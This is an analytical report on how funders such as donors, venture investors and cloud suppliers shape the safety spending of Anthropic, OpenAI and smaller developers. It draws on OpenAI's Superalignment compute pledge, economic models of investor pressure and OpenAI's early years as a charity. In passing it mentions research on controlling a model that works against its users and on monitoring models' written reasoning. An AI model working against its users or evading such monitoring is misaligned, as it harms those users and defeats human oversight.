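# How Funding Sources Shape the Incentives of Safety-Focused AI Developers

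## What safety-focused AI developers are and why they need outside money

Safety-focused AI developers are organisations that build or train AI systems and publicly give safety as a main reason for existing. Safety here covers harm from people who misuse a system and harm from a system that pursues something its makers did not want, up to the loss of human control over very capable machines. The smallest developers run on a few million dollars a year and the largest spend billions a month. Nearly all have relied on outside money for much of their existence, from donors, governments, venture funds, cloud and chip companies, buyers of digital tokens and, most recently, the stock market. Observers disagree about how much the source of the money changes what a developer works on, how fast it moves and what it gives up for safety.

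### Who counts

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is the clearest large example of a safety-focused developer. Former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, gives that purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a charity and counts as safety-focused because of its founding charter. In that charter, as quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025), OpenAI promised to avoid a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

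Some startups are also safety-focused developers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped start Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and said then that the company would sell nothing until it had built a safe system smarter than people. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to build AI that is safe by design. Two other nonprofits are EleutherAI, which studies how models reach their decisions and maintains public training data, and Redwood Research, which tests ways of keeping a model under control even if it works against its users.

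Developers call themselves safety-focused without certification from any regulator or auditor, and others dispute the label. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" in order to sound like a normal business. His complaint is about the wording of a document for investors, and it doesn't establish what the company actually sacrifices for safety. EleutherAI's dispute with OpenAI is more fundamental. EleutherAI grew out of a group of researchers who were angry that OpenAI had not released the code of its 2020 model GPT-3. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, holds that a developer worried about its model's dangers should not decide who gets to study them. It is therefore hard to predict what an organisation will do from its stated concern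 for safety.

### What the work costs

EleutherAI's annual budget was under $3 million in early 2025. Biderman told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the group no longer tries to build the largest open models because others do that with far more money. She once turned down a venture capitalist who promised to raise $100 million for the group if it gave up its charitable status.

A single frontier training run costs far more than that offer. A training run is the computation that turns large amounts of text and other data into a working model, and a "frontier" run produces one of the most capable models of its day. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train. By July 2026 the most expensive run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023, according to a chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* based on estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Those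 estimates cover only hardware and energy. A 2024 Epoch AI study that also counted people found that research staff made up 29–49% of the cost of developing a model and hardware 47–67%.

The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a model. Before that run, developers pay for smaller-scale experiments, the production of artificial training data, and models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on research compute (the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run AI systems), and only about $500 million of that on the final runs of released models. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs accounted for 23% and 12% of research compute spending. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars,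 but they suggest that the total computing cost of a new model is between four and ten times the cost of its final run.

A frontier company has to pay for serving its customers as well as for research. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. EleutherAI's yearly budget would cover less than half an hour of that spending. Nearly $10 billion of the total went to compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by You, puts the figure for all of 2023 at $433 million. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, which Epoch AI puts at roughly three times its 2025 budget.

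### Why customers did not pay for it

Revenue falls short mostly because it arrives too late. A developer has to pay for chips and researchers months or years before it has a model to sell. If the next model costs several times as much as the last, income from the last one falls short again, even when it sells well.

OpenAI needed outside money before it had any product. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that around 2017 its researchers saw results keep improving as they used more computing power, so the organisation went looking for "much more compute than we had originally planned". He says OpenAI's people believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier and so to influence what artificial general intelligence, or AGI (a system as able as any person), would do to the world.

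A safety-focused developer needs billions of dollars only if safety work has to happen at the frontier. EleutherAI operates on millions because it does not compete there. Pachocki argues for working at the frontier. One of OpenAI's main safety tools is reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and that tool became possible only once the company had built models that reason this way. The argument is serious, but it comes from an executive whose company depends on its being right.

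Anthropic also needed outside money from the start. Its first funding round, in 2021, raised $124 million for initial research, according to Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. Four years later, its revenue still did not cover its costs. Projections from December 2025, which Epoch AI takes from press reports, showed a loss for the year of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. The newsletter analysis *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $13.07 billion and its costs as $34 billion, based on an audited statement that the writer Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified.

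By August 2026, Anthropic's sales were reportedly running at $65 billion a year and OpenAI's at over $40 billion (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*). Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion. So Anthropic no longer depends on outside money to keep operating from month to month. That money now backs its growth, including about $895 billion of contracts, nearly all for future computing capacity. A research nonprofit with nothing to sell still needs outside money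 to operate, as Anthropic did in 2021.

### Safety investment and the trouble of measuring it

Safety investment here means the staff, computing power and time that a developer devotes to making its systems less dangerous, and the revenue it forgoes to do so. All four are hard to measure, which makes it harder to tell whether funders change how much a developer invests in safety.

Safety spending is hard to measure even for staff, which looks like the easiest category, because much of safety researchers' work also improves the product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and training then pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. The method came out of research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems try to do what people would consider right, and it also made chatbots good enough to sell. Pachocki describes progress on alignment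 and monitoring as "very intertwined with general AI progress". An accountant could justify recording the same researcher's salary under either safety or product development. Outsiders have even less information. When Epoch AI divided AI companies' spending into research compute, other compute, staff and the rest, it could not separate out even Anthropic's total staff costs.

Compute raises the same problem, because safety experiments and product experiments run on the same chips and companies rarely disclose how they divide them. A developer that delays a model loses income and some of its lead over rivals. To measure that loss, outsiders would need to know when the model would otherwise have come out, and they can't distinguish a safety delay from an engineering delay. Pachocki writes that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but does not name a threshold that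 would trigger this.

A developer forgoes revenue when it withholds a product, restricts it or refuses to sell it to some customers. For instance, Anthropic offers its Mythos 5.1 model only through programmes for trusted users, although the same underlying model, with different safeguards, is on general sale as Fable 5.1. The only figure available is Anthropic's estimate, reported by Sacra, that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 to $2.3 billion of $33.2 billion. Anthropic received this money, so the figure gives at most a rough idea of what stricter enforcement would have cost. Some of those customers may also have broken rules unrelated to safety.

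Accounting rules have no category for safety. When Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion funding round in May, it listed safety and interpretability research as one use of the money, along with more compute and bigger products, but did not say how much would go to each. As a result, nobody can compare developers' safety budgets by type of funder, and the evidence on AI has to come from individual cases.

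### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute, 2023–2024

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. The company promised that over four years it would give this work 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date".

The size of the pledge was unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team's work, who said the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it at the end. The words "to date" also limited the pledge to a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, while the company kept growing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at about threefold a year. If computing capacity grew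 at that rate, 20% of the July 2023 capacity would be only about 2% of the total two years later.

Kahn's half-dozen sources said the team never got close to 20% under any interpretation of that figure. OpenAI set compute budgets each quarter, and its leadership routinely rejected the team's requests for extra capacity in between. According to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team, which still had about 25 members. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". That August a former colleague, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune (2024) that resignations had decimated the company's AGI safety researchers.

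In a letter to US senators that summer, OpenAI said that the 20% had always been for safety work across the whole company over several years, and that it was keeping its promise. The original announcement partly supports this, because it said that many teams would contribute. But the letter gave no figures, and under the most generous interpretation of the promise, OpenAI has until July 2027 to fulfill it.

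The case is weak evidence about funders. Kahn's account doesn't mention any investor. Five of his sources say the compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost his standing in the company once Altman returned. Another says the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Either commercial pressure or an internal power struggle would fit Leike's remark about products, and the record isn't enough to distinguish them. The case is better evidence that outsiders may be unable to establish whether a safety-focused developer kept a promise about safety investment, even when the promise was public and numerical.

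### The kinds of funding

Seven kinds of outside money matter for these developers.

- Philanthropy is a gift or grant from a person or foundation that asks for no repayment and no share of profits.
- Government grants pay for research that a state wants done. Government contracts buy a product or service, which makes the state a customer.
- Venture capital funds pool money from their own investors and buy shares in young companies, hoping to sell them years later at a much higher price.
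- Strategic investors are operating companies that invest partly to help their own business, for example by selling more cloud services.
- In a compute-for-equity deal, a supplier of compute receives shares in the developer, or buys shares with money that returns to it as purchases.
- Token sales raise money from buyers of a tradable digital asset, which may give use of a service, a vote or only the hope of resale.
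- Public shareholders buy shares on a stock exchange, as they have been able to do with Anthropic since November 2026, and can sell them on any trading day.

Funding for safety-focused AI developers can mix philanthropic and commercial interests. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a large donor to AI safety, led Anthropic's first funding round, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of the foundation Open Philanthropy, joined it. Both donate to safety research, but in this round they bought shares. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, later took a stake in Anthropic with the stated aim of holding the company to its ethical commitments. EleutherAI has taken grants from foundations and from AI companies. Google owns part of Anthropic, rents it large amounts of computing capacity and sells a rival model, Gemini, to many of the same customers.

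## Four ways a funder can change a developer's decisions

Google can influence Anthropic as a part-owner, a supplier of computing capacity and a source of future money. In general, a funder can affect a developer's decisions through four channels: its claim on returns, its control rights, its time horizon and the developer's dependence on it. Most funders have several of these at once, but each can work without the others, and a legal safeguard that blocks one may leave the rest open.

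### The four channels

A return claim is what a developer owes a funder if it succeeds: a share of profits, a royalty, a repayment or, for a gift, nothing. It can matter even when the funder has no say. In its registration statement, Anthropic describes Class N shares, which carry the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but almost no votes. Suppose an investor bought some of these years ago, supplies nothing else and will never invest again. That investor can't remove a director or hold back a payment. Anthropic's directors must still weigh its financial interest against the company's public purpose, so a safety delay that lowers profits counts as a cost. On its own this is probably a weak force, because the investor can't make the directors give its interest much weight. (Most real holders of Class N shares are business partners of Anthropic, who have other channels too.)

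A control right is a formal power over decisions, such as a vote, a board seat, a veto or a contract condition. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold special shares that let them elect and remove a majority of the company's directors, but the shares pay them nothing and they have no financial stake in the company. Although the trust isn't a funder, a foundation that made a gift on condition that it got a board seat would be in much the same position.

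The horizon is the time by which a funder needs a result or its money back. A foundation might make a single two-year grant with no claim on profits, no board seat and no chance of renewal. The researchers would owe it only a result within two years, so they would tend to pick a question they could answer by then over a more important one that needs six. Venture investors also have a horizon, though a longer one. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the legal scholar Gad Weiss (2026) cites industry data for 2011 to 2023 in which US startups took roughly five to eight years on average from their first venture investment to a sale or stock market listing.

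Dependence is how badly a developer would suffer if one funder withheld the next payment, whatever that funder's formal rights. Suppose a research nonprofit gets nine-tenths of its budget from one donor, who has no board seat, has no claim on profits and has set no deadline. The director will still hesitate to publish something the donor would hate, even without a threat. The donor may never learn that the director held back.

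Anthropic's ties to its cloud suppliers are similar in some ways, but on a much larger scale. Liyanage (2026) reports in *Amazon, Alphabet profit from Anthropic’s IPO* that Amazon has invested $13 billion since 2023 and is Anthropic's main cloud provider. Google's parent, Alphabet, has committed up to $40 billion on condition that Anthropic reaches certain milestones. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that contracts published with the share offering allow Google to tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. They also cap Amazon's stake at 12%, which limits its claim on returns but doesn't reduce Anthropic's need for its data centres. If Google does set revenue targets, a safety delay could cost Anthropic both sales and a funding instalment.

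A developer's dependence on its funders can also override formal control of the company. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which had full legal authority over the company, removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI with capital and computing power, announced that Altman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft. Other investors considered writing their holdings down to zero, and almost all the employees threatened to quit. Five days later the board reinstated Altman, and three of the four directors who had wanted him out lost their seats. Weiss notes that commentators often use the episode to argue that formal control of an AI startup can mean very little. It is less clear how much the funders mattered, because the employees' threat might have been enough to bring Altman back without any pressure from investors.

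### Weiss's example of a withheld payment

A developer can give in to a funder even when its managers are neither greedy nor weak, as a small example from Weiss shows. A startup is working on its first product, and the people in control want only what is best for society. The product would have a net social value of V (its benefits to the public minus its harms). A safety feature would add 10 to that value but make the product somewhat less profitable. The startup is almost out of cash, and its investor, who doesn't care about social value, threatens to withhold all further money unless the product ships at once without the feature. If the startup closes, the net social value is 0.

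| Value without the feature | Value with the feature | What managers do if nobody threatens them | What managers do under the threat | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Release nothing (0) | Close (0) | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Add the feature and release (5) | Close (0) | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Add the feature and release (15) | Release without the feature (5) | 10 |

At −15 the product is harmful even with the feature. The managers would never release it, so the threat changes nothing.

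At −5, the product is harmful without the feature and useful with it. Under the threat, the managers can only ship a harmful product or close, so they close. Although they refuse to do anything wrong, the public still loses a product worth 5.

When the product is worth 5 to society without the feature, shipping it does more good than letting the company die. The managers are as public-spirited as the ones who closed their company, but here that leads them to give in, and society gets 5 when it could have had 15.

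In general, society's loss is the larger of V + 10 and 0, minus the larger of V and 0. The loss is at most 10, the value of the feature, and it equals 10 whenever the product is worth releasing without the feature. A safety-focused developer is likely to believe this is true of its own product.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The example needs four assumptions, and none of them is safe.

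An investor's threat to withhold funding has to be credible. Suppose the investor's stake would be worth $100 million if the product shipped now and $90 million if it shipped later with an added safety feature, and that the extra work needs another $20 million. If the managers insist on the feature, the investor can pay and come out $70 million ahead or walk away with nothing, so the threat is a bluff. It becomes credible if the safer product would bring the investor less than $20 million, or if the investor has thirty other startups and wants all of them to know that it follows through. Weiss argues that only managers determined to minimise risk no matter what could fully resist this pressure, and that such managers would harm society by blocking useful products. But managers only have to convince the investor that they might be that determined.

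There also has to be no other funder available. Weiss thinks this holds because outsiders take it as a bad sign when an existing investor refuses to pay. That seems right for a young company with one main backer, but the loss to society falls quickly once there is an alternative. If finding new money causes a delay that reduces the public benefit by 3, the managers in the last row of the table can refuse, raise the money elsewhere and release a product worth 12. Society then loses 3 instead of 10. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has $131 billion in cash, which would make it far less dependent on one backer's money than Weiss's startup. Computing capacity is probably harder to replace at short notice.

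The third assumption is that the investor ignores social value. Many funders of safety-focused developers say they consider it, and even a selfish investor may worry about lawsuits or a ruined brand. Dependence can also improve safety, because a donor who cares about safety could threaten to withhold money unless a careless developer adds the feature. Dependence makes a developer do more of what its funder wants, so its effect on safety depends on the funder.

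Finally, closing has to be worth exactly zero. If the staff would go on to do useful safety work elsewhere, closing might be worth 8. The threat then makes society worse off by 0, 0 and 7 in the three cases, since the managers have a good alternative. If a more careless rival would take the startup's place, closing might be worth −10, and the losses become 5, 10 and 10. In the middle case the managers now ship a product they know to be harmful, because they think closing would be worse. A developer that believes the world needs it at the frontier is therefore easier for a funder to pressure than one that believes closing would do no harm.

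### Manso's model and slow research

Weiss's investor makes a demand, but a funder can also change what researchers work on just by how long it waits for results and what it pays for. The standard model of this is by the economist Gustavo Manso. In each of two periods, a worker chooses whether to use a familiar method, try a new one or shirk (Manso (2011), *Motivating Innovation*). Only the familiar method has a known chance of success. The funder sees whether the worker succeeded but not which method the worker chose.

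In Manso's example, the familiar method works half the time, and the new method has a 30% chance of working at first. If the new method works, the worker's estimate for the next attempt rises to 70%. If it fails, the worker goes back to the familiar method. Using the familiar method twice gives 1 success on average. Trying the new method first gives 0.3 + (0.3 × 0.7) + (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.86, so it isn't worthwhile over two periods.

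But exploring does better with more time. After the first period, it yields 0.56 successes per period, compared with 0.5 for the familiar method. If the worker sticks with whichever method the first trial favoured, exploring is ahead after five periods, by 2.54 to 2.5. A funder who needs results in four periods should therefore not pay for the experiment, while one who can wait for five should, even though they have the same goal and differ only in their time horizon.

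A patient funder still has to get the worker to take the risk. Rewarding early success backfires, because the familiar method is more likely to produce it. Manso shows that the best contract for exploration pays nothing for success in the first period and saves the rewards for success in the second. If the new method is risky enough and takes enough effort, the contract even pays for early failure, because an early failure is better evidence that the worker tried the new method than two successes are. With the numbers above, a worker who explores has a 70% chance of failing at first, compared with 50% for one who plays safe, and a 21% chance of succeeding twice, compared with 25%. The large reward for succeeding twice stops the worker from failing on purpose.

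All this requires the funder to commit in advance. Manso proves that a series of short contracts can't reproduce the best long one. With his numbers, short contracts can get a worker to try a new method only if it takes less than about 28% of the effort of the familiar one. Threatening to stop paying after a failure discourages shirking, but it also discourages trying anything new.

Much safety research resembles the new method in Manso's model. For example, nobody knows whether researchers will ever be able to read a large AI model's goals from its internal workings, and most early attempts will probably fail. If Manso is right, funders who review progress every few months and pay for fixed deliverables will get steady improvements to known techniques, such as better filters for dangerous requests, while funders who commit for years and tolerate failed projects will get more attempts at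 something new. But an investor could use the same patient contract to pay for risky research into more powerful models, so patience helps safety only if someone involved wants safety. It also helps less if dangerous systems arrive before the research produces results, because the researchers' time is then limited however long the funder is willing to wait.

*Innovation and the Financial Guillotine* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) is the main reply to Manso. It points out that a funder who commits to tolerating failure gives up the option to stop. One of its examples is a project whose first stage has a 20% chance of working, after which the second stage is 99% certain to work. If the stages cost $1 million and $10 million, success pays $50 million, and a project that fails its first stage is worthless, the expected payoff is $9.9 million. An investor who can stop after a failed first stage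 expects to spend $3 million and make a profit, while one who has promised to continue regardless spends $11 million and expects to lose money. Investors who tolerate failure therefore choose safer projects, and the most radical projects either go to investors who are quick to stop funding them or go unfunded.

Both arguments can be true, because Manso studies what researchers do once they have money, while Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf study who gets it. Funders who don't need a profit can avoid the problem, and Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf give the Manhattan Project and the Moon landings as examples. A donor or a government could be patient and still fund radical work. In separate work on financing risk, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that when investors expect money to be scarce later, they back less innovative firms now. Fear that later funding won't arrive can therefore affect which developers get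 started.

### Telling a funder's effect from a selection effect

Funders and founders choose each other, so finding that developers with patient funders do more safety research wouldn't show that patience caused it. The difference may have existed before the funding. Anthropic is an obvious candidate for this selection effect. Jaan Tallinn, who was already giving money to AI safety, led the first investment in Anthropic, whose founders already cared about safety. Anthropic's later safety work might owe a lot to Tallinn's money, or it might have been much the same with a different investor.

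Researchers have four main ways of dealing with this. The cleanest is a lottery. If a funder picks winners at random from a pool of good applicants, winners and losers differ only by chance, and with enough applicants those differences average out. A foundation could do this with small research grants, but no one will allocate a multibillion-dollar investment at random.

Score cut-offs are the next best method. If an agency funds every proposal that scores 70 or more, proposals that score 71 are probably about as good as those that score 69, so researchers can compare what happens to each. They learn about borderline applicants this way, but very little about outstanding ones.

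Sudden funding losses are useful for studying dependence on a funder when the cause has nothing to do with the groups that lose the money. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its charitable fund stopped paying AI safety groups for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research. What such groups cut first would be good evidence of that dependence. But a shock like this usually has several effects at once. It may also frighten other donors, which would make the effect of the lost money harder to isolate.

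The last method compares changes over time. If funded developers raise the share of their staff working on safety by 5 percentage points, and similar unfunded developers raise theirs by 3, the estimated effect of the funding is 2 points. Permanent differences between the groups cancel out. The estimate is wrong if the funded developers would have grown faster even without the funding, which is quite likely when funders are good at spotting developers that are about to grow.

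In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) used this last method to test Manso's theory on biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, tolerates early failure and gives its scientists a lot of freedom. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health last three to five years, have more specific aims and stop at once if the agency doesn't renew them. The study tracked the work of 73 scientists from when they won Howard Hughes support, between 1993 and 1995, through 2006, according to MIT News. It compared them with 393 government-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes and 92 who held a special grant for highly promising projects, giving more weight to those who most resembled the Howard Hughes group.

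The Howard Hughes scientists published high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and their work moved into new topics. This is fairly strong support for Manso. It isn't conclusive, because the weighting can only use what is on a scientist's record, and a selection panel may see promise that the record doesn't show. The study also can't separate the effects of patience and freedom, since the scientists got both.

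Evidence on investors supports the same conclusion but is weaker. In *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, Tian and Wang (2014) measured how willing venture funds were to keep investing in startups that were doing badly. Startups with more tolerant backers were more innovative, especially where the risk of failure was high, and they argue that matching between funds and startups doesn't explain this. However, every startup in the sample had gone public, so the study can't show which projects the tolerant funds turned down, and Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's objection is about those projects.

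None of these methods works well on the largest AI developers, because there are so few such companies. Weiss declines to judge OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures by their results because two companies are too few to separate the effect of a structure from everything else about the company. The effects of their funders are hard to isolate for the same reason. Within a few years, OpenAI took Microsoft's money, launched ChatGPT and went through a leadership fight, so a before-and-after comparison of its safety work would reflect the combined effect of all three.

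## Philanthropy: gifts, foundation grants and donors who own shares in AI companies

OpenAI's early years are simpler to interpret, because it relied mainly on donations from its launch in December 2015 until 2019. At the launch it described its research as "free from financial obligations" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Nobody could claim a share of its profits then, but donors still influenced how fast OpenAI tried to move and who would control it.

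### Gifts, grants and shares

The form of the money partly determines what a donor can ask for. A developer can spend an unrestricted gift on anything within its charitable purpose, but must spend a restricted grant on a stated use, such as a particular study. It must repay a recoverable grant if a stated event happens, such as the project starting to earn money. Otherwise, the foundation writes the grant off. A foundation can also buy shares, which makes it an investor like any other except that its gains must go to charity.

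Suppose a foundation puts $5 million into a young developer.

| Form of the $5 million | Limits on spending | What the foundation gets if the developer fails | What it gets if the developer comes to be worth $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted gift | Any charitable purpose | Nothing | Nothing |
| Restricted grant | The stated use only | Nothing | Nothing |
| Recoverable grant | Usually a stated use | Nothing | $5 million |
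| Shares (5% of the company) | Few or none | Probably nothing | $25 million |

The recoverable grant gives the foundation a claim on the project's returns, capped at $5 million. The foundation wants the project to earn something, but has no financial reason to care about earnings beyond that amount.

### The case for donors, and where it is weak

The argument that philanthropy protects safety work is that donors, unlike shareholders, have no claim on a developer's profits. If a developer holds back a model for six months to test it, shareholders lose six months of profit, while donors lose nothing. A developer funded by donors can also work on problems that no customer would pay it to solve. It should therefore find it easier to give up time and revenue for safety than one funded by investors.

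This is right about return claims, but it leaves out the other three channels: donors choose topics, can attach control rights to a gift, and decide whether to fund again. In a May 2026 post-mortem, the founder of Coordinal Research, an independent AI safety project, described having "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article critical of AI safety funding, quotes the post-mortem. The founder complained of six-month grant cycles with no contact in between. Coefficient Giving, the foundation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, turned down the project's request for $1 million. A rejected applicant isn't a neutral witness, but in Manso's model, funding in stages like this does discourage people from trying new methods.

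Donors can offer better terms. The biologists in Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso's study held Howard Hughes appointments that ran for five years, and those who lost their appointments got about two more years of funding while they wound down. They produced more high-impact papers, but also 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than the least-cited of their own earlier work. If the institute had only picked better scientists, one would expect fewer flops. Manso's theory predicts more of both when funders tolerate failure. But the effect came from the terms of the funding, not its charitable source. A government could copy those terms, and Coordinal's founder describes philanthropic funding without them.

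### OpenAI's years as a charity, 2015–2019

In May 2015, Altman suggested a nonprofit whose staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". A month later, he wrote to Elon Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement" of the new organisation. Both messages are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought that would sound hopeless and told them to announce $1 billion, adding "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide". According to an account OpenAI (2024) published after Musk sued, the charity received less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy puts the total at about $137 million over four years, about 14% of the amount announced.

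Charitable status helped OpenAI with hiring. According to the Chronicle, Brockman offered jobs to ten leading researchers at a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted. But by January 2018 Brockman was telling Musk that pay was almost the only reason OpenAI lost people.

Musk was a donor with no claim to a financial return, yet he pushed OpenAI to move quickly. In February 2016 he told Brockman and Sutskever that it needed to achieve "something significant in the next 6 to 9 months", according to emails that OpenAI (2024) released during the lawsuit. He was worried about DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and wanted to attract talented people before it pulled ahead. Sutskever answered that a result big enough to change the field would take longer. Competition with DeepMind had led a donor to apply much the same pressure that an impatient shareholder might have.

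In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid at $10 million a year, to try to make the company safer. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and the foundation offered general support in return for a board seat for its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. The grant thus gave the foundation some control and was paid in stages, but gave it no claim to a financial return. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the partnership to do more good than the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week, encourage alignment research and, with one other director, oversee safety and governance. After three years the foundation would consider renewing the grant, based on whether OpenAI was reducing the risks of AI or the foundation's involvement was helping it to do so.

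The blogger Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI's real gain was the endorsement of a funder known for worrying about AI risk. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman assumed that $30 million meant little to OpenAI, which was reasonable when OpenAI appeared to have $1 billion. But $30 million was more than a fifth of everything OpenAI raised as a charity, so the money probably mattered as well as the endorsement. The effect of the board seat is less clear. Karnofsky held it when OpenAI turned to investors in 2019, so either the seat gave the foundation too little power to prevent that, or Karnofsky didn't object.

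When OpenAI was looking for more computing power in 2017, its leaders began to discuss a for-profit company with Musk. By OpenAI's account, he demanded a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that the plan could give him absolute control over AGI. Nine minutes later, Musk replied that he would "no longer fund OpenAI" until they had made a firm commitment to stay. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and operations. In October, according to OpenAI, Musk's go-between said Musk wanted two more board seats while OpenAI remained a nonprofit. Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018.

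Sutskever and Brockman also admitted in their email that they had not challenged Musk over control because they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions. OpenAI had no investors at the time, but the prospect of owning shares was enough to keep two of its founders quiet about what they later called the risk of an "AGI dictatorship".

In January 2018 Brockman reported that possible backers had an "appetite for donations" and that the same people had a "very large appetite for investments". OpenAI also considered selling tokens, which Musk opposed. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. Musk replied that several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". In March 2019 OpenAI announced a company that could take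 investors' money, with a cap on their profits.

OpenAI chose which of these emails to publish, and did so to win a lawsuit. But its claim that donations could not fund frontier AI development fits what happened at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set up Ai2 in 2014 with a similar mission and later endowed it with $125 million. It is still a nonprofit and releases open models, but it doesn't try to match the largest commercial ones. Some of its work now goes into software that detects illegal fishing and tracks wildlife. So a charity with about as much money as OpenAI had could stay a charity if it was willing to stop competing at the frontier. This compares only two organisations, and Ai2 also had a founder who kept funding it.

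### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts Musk's contributions at $38 million and reports Brockman's testimony that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Musk wanted Altman removed from the board and damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm. According to The Decoder (2026), OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had given the money without conditions and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with DeepMind.

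On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. The time limit was three years, and the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose (Fortune, 2026). Musk then promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

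The verdict therefore leaves open whether a donor can hold a developer to a promise to remain a charity, but it suggests that donors should get any such promise in writing and act quickly if the developer breaks it. In the United States, policing charities is mainly the job of state attorneys general. The Omidyar Network helped petition California's attorney general to examine OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit. It already owned part of Anthropic, so it stood to gain if OpenAI found it harder to raise money. Its motives may have been entirely charitable, but outsiders can't verify that.

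OpenAI's change in legal structure has also made fundraising harder for other nonprofits. Biderman told the Chronicle that when she seeks money for EleutherAI, foundations ask her, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?"

### When a few donors supply most of the money

OpenAI survived Musk's refusal to pay because another rich donor covered the gap. Smaller safety groups lost one of their largest donors when FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. FTX's charitable fund, the Future Fund, had opened that February and made about $32 million of AI safety grants by August. Open Philanthropy spent about $73 million on AI safety in all of 2022. After the bankruptcy filing, recipients had to return many of the grants from the previous three months.

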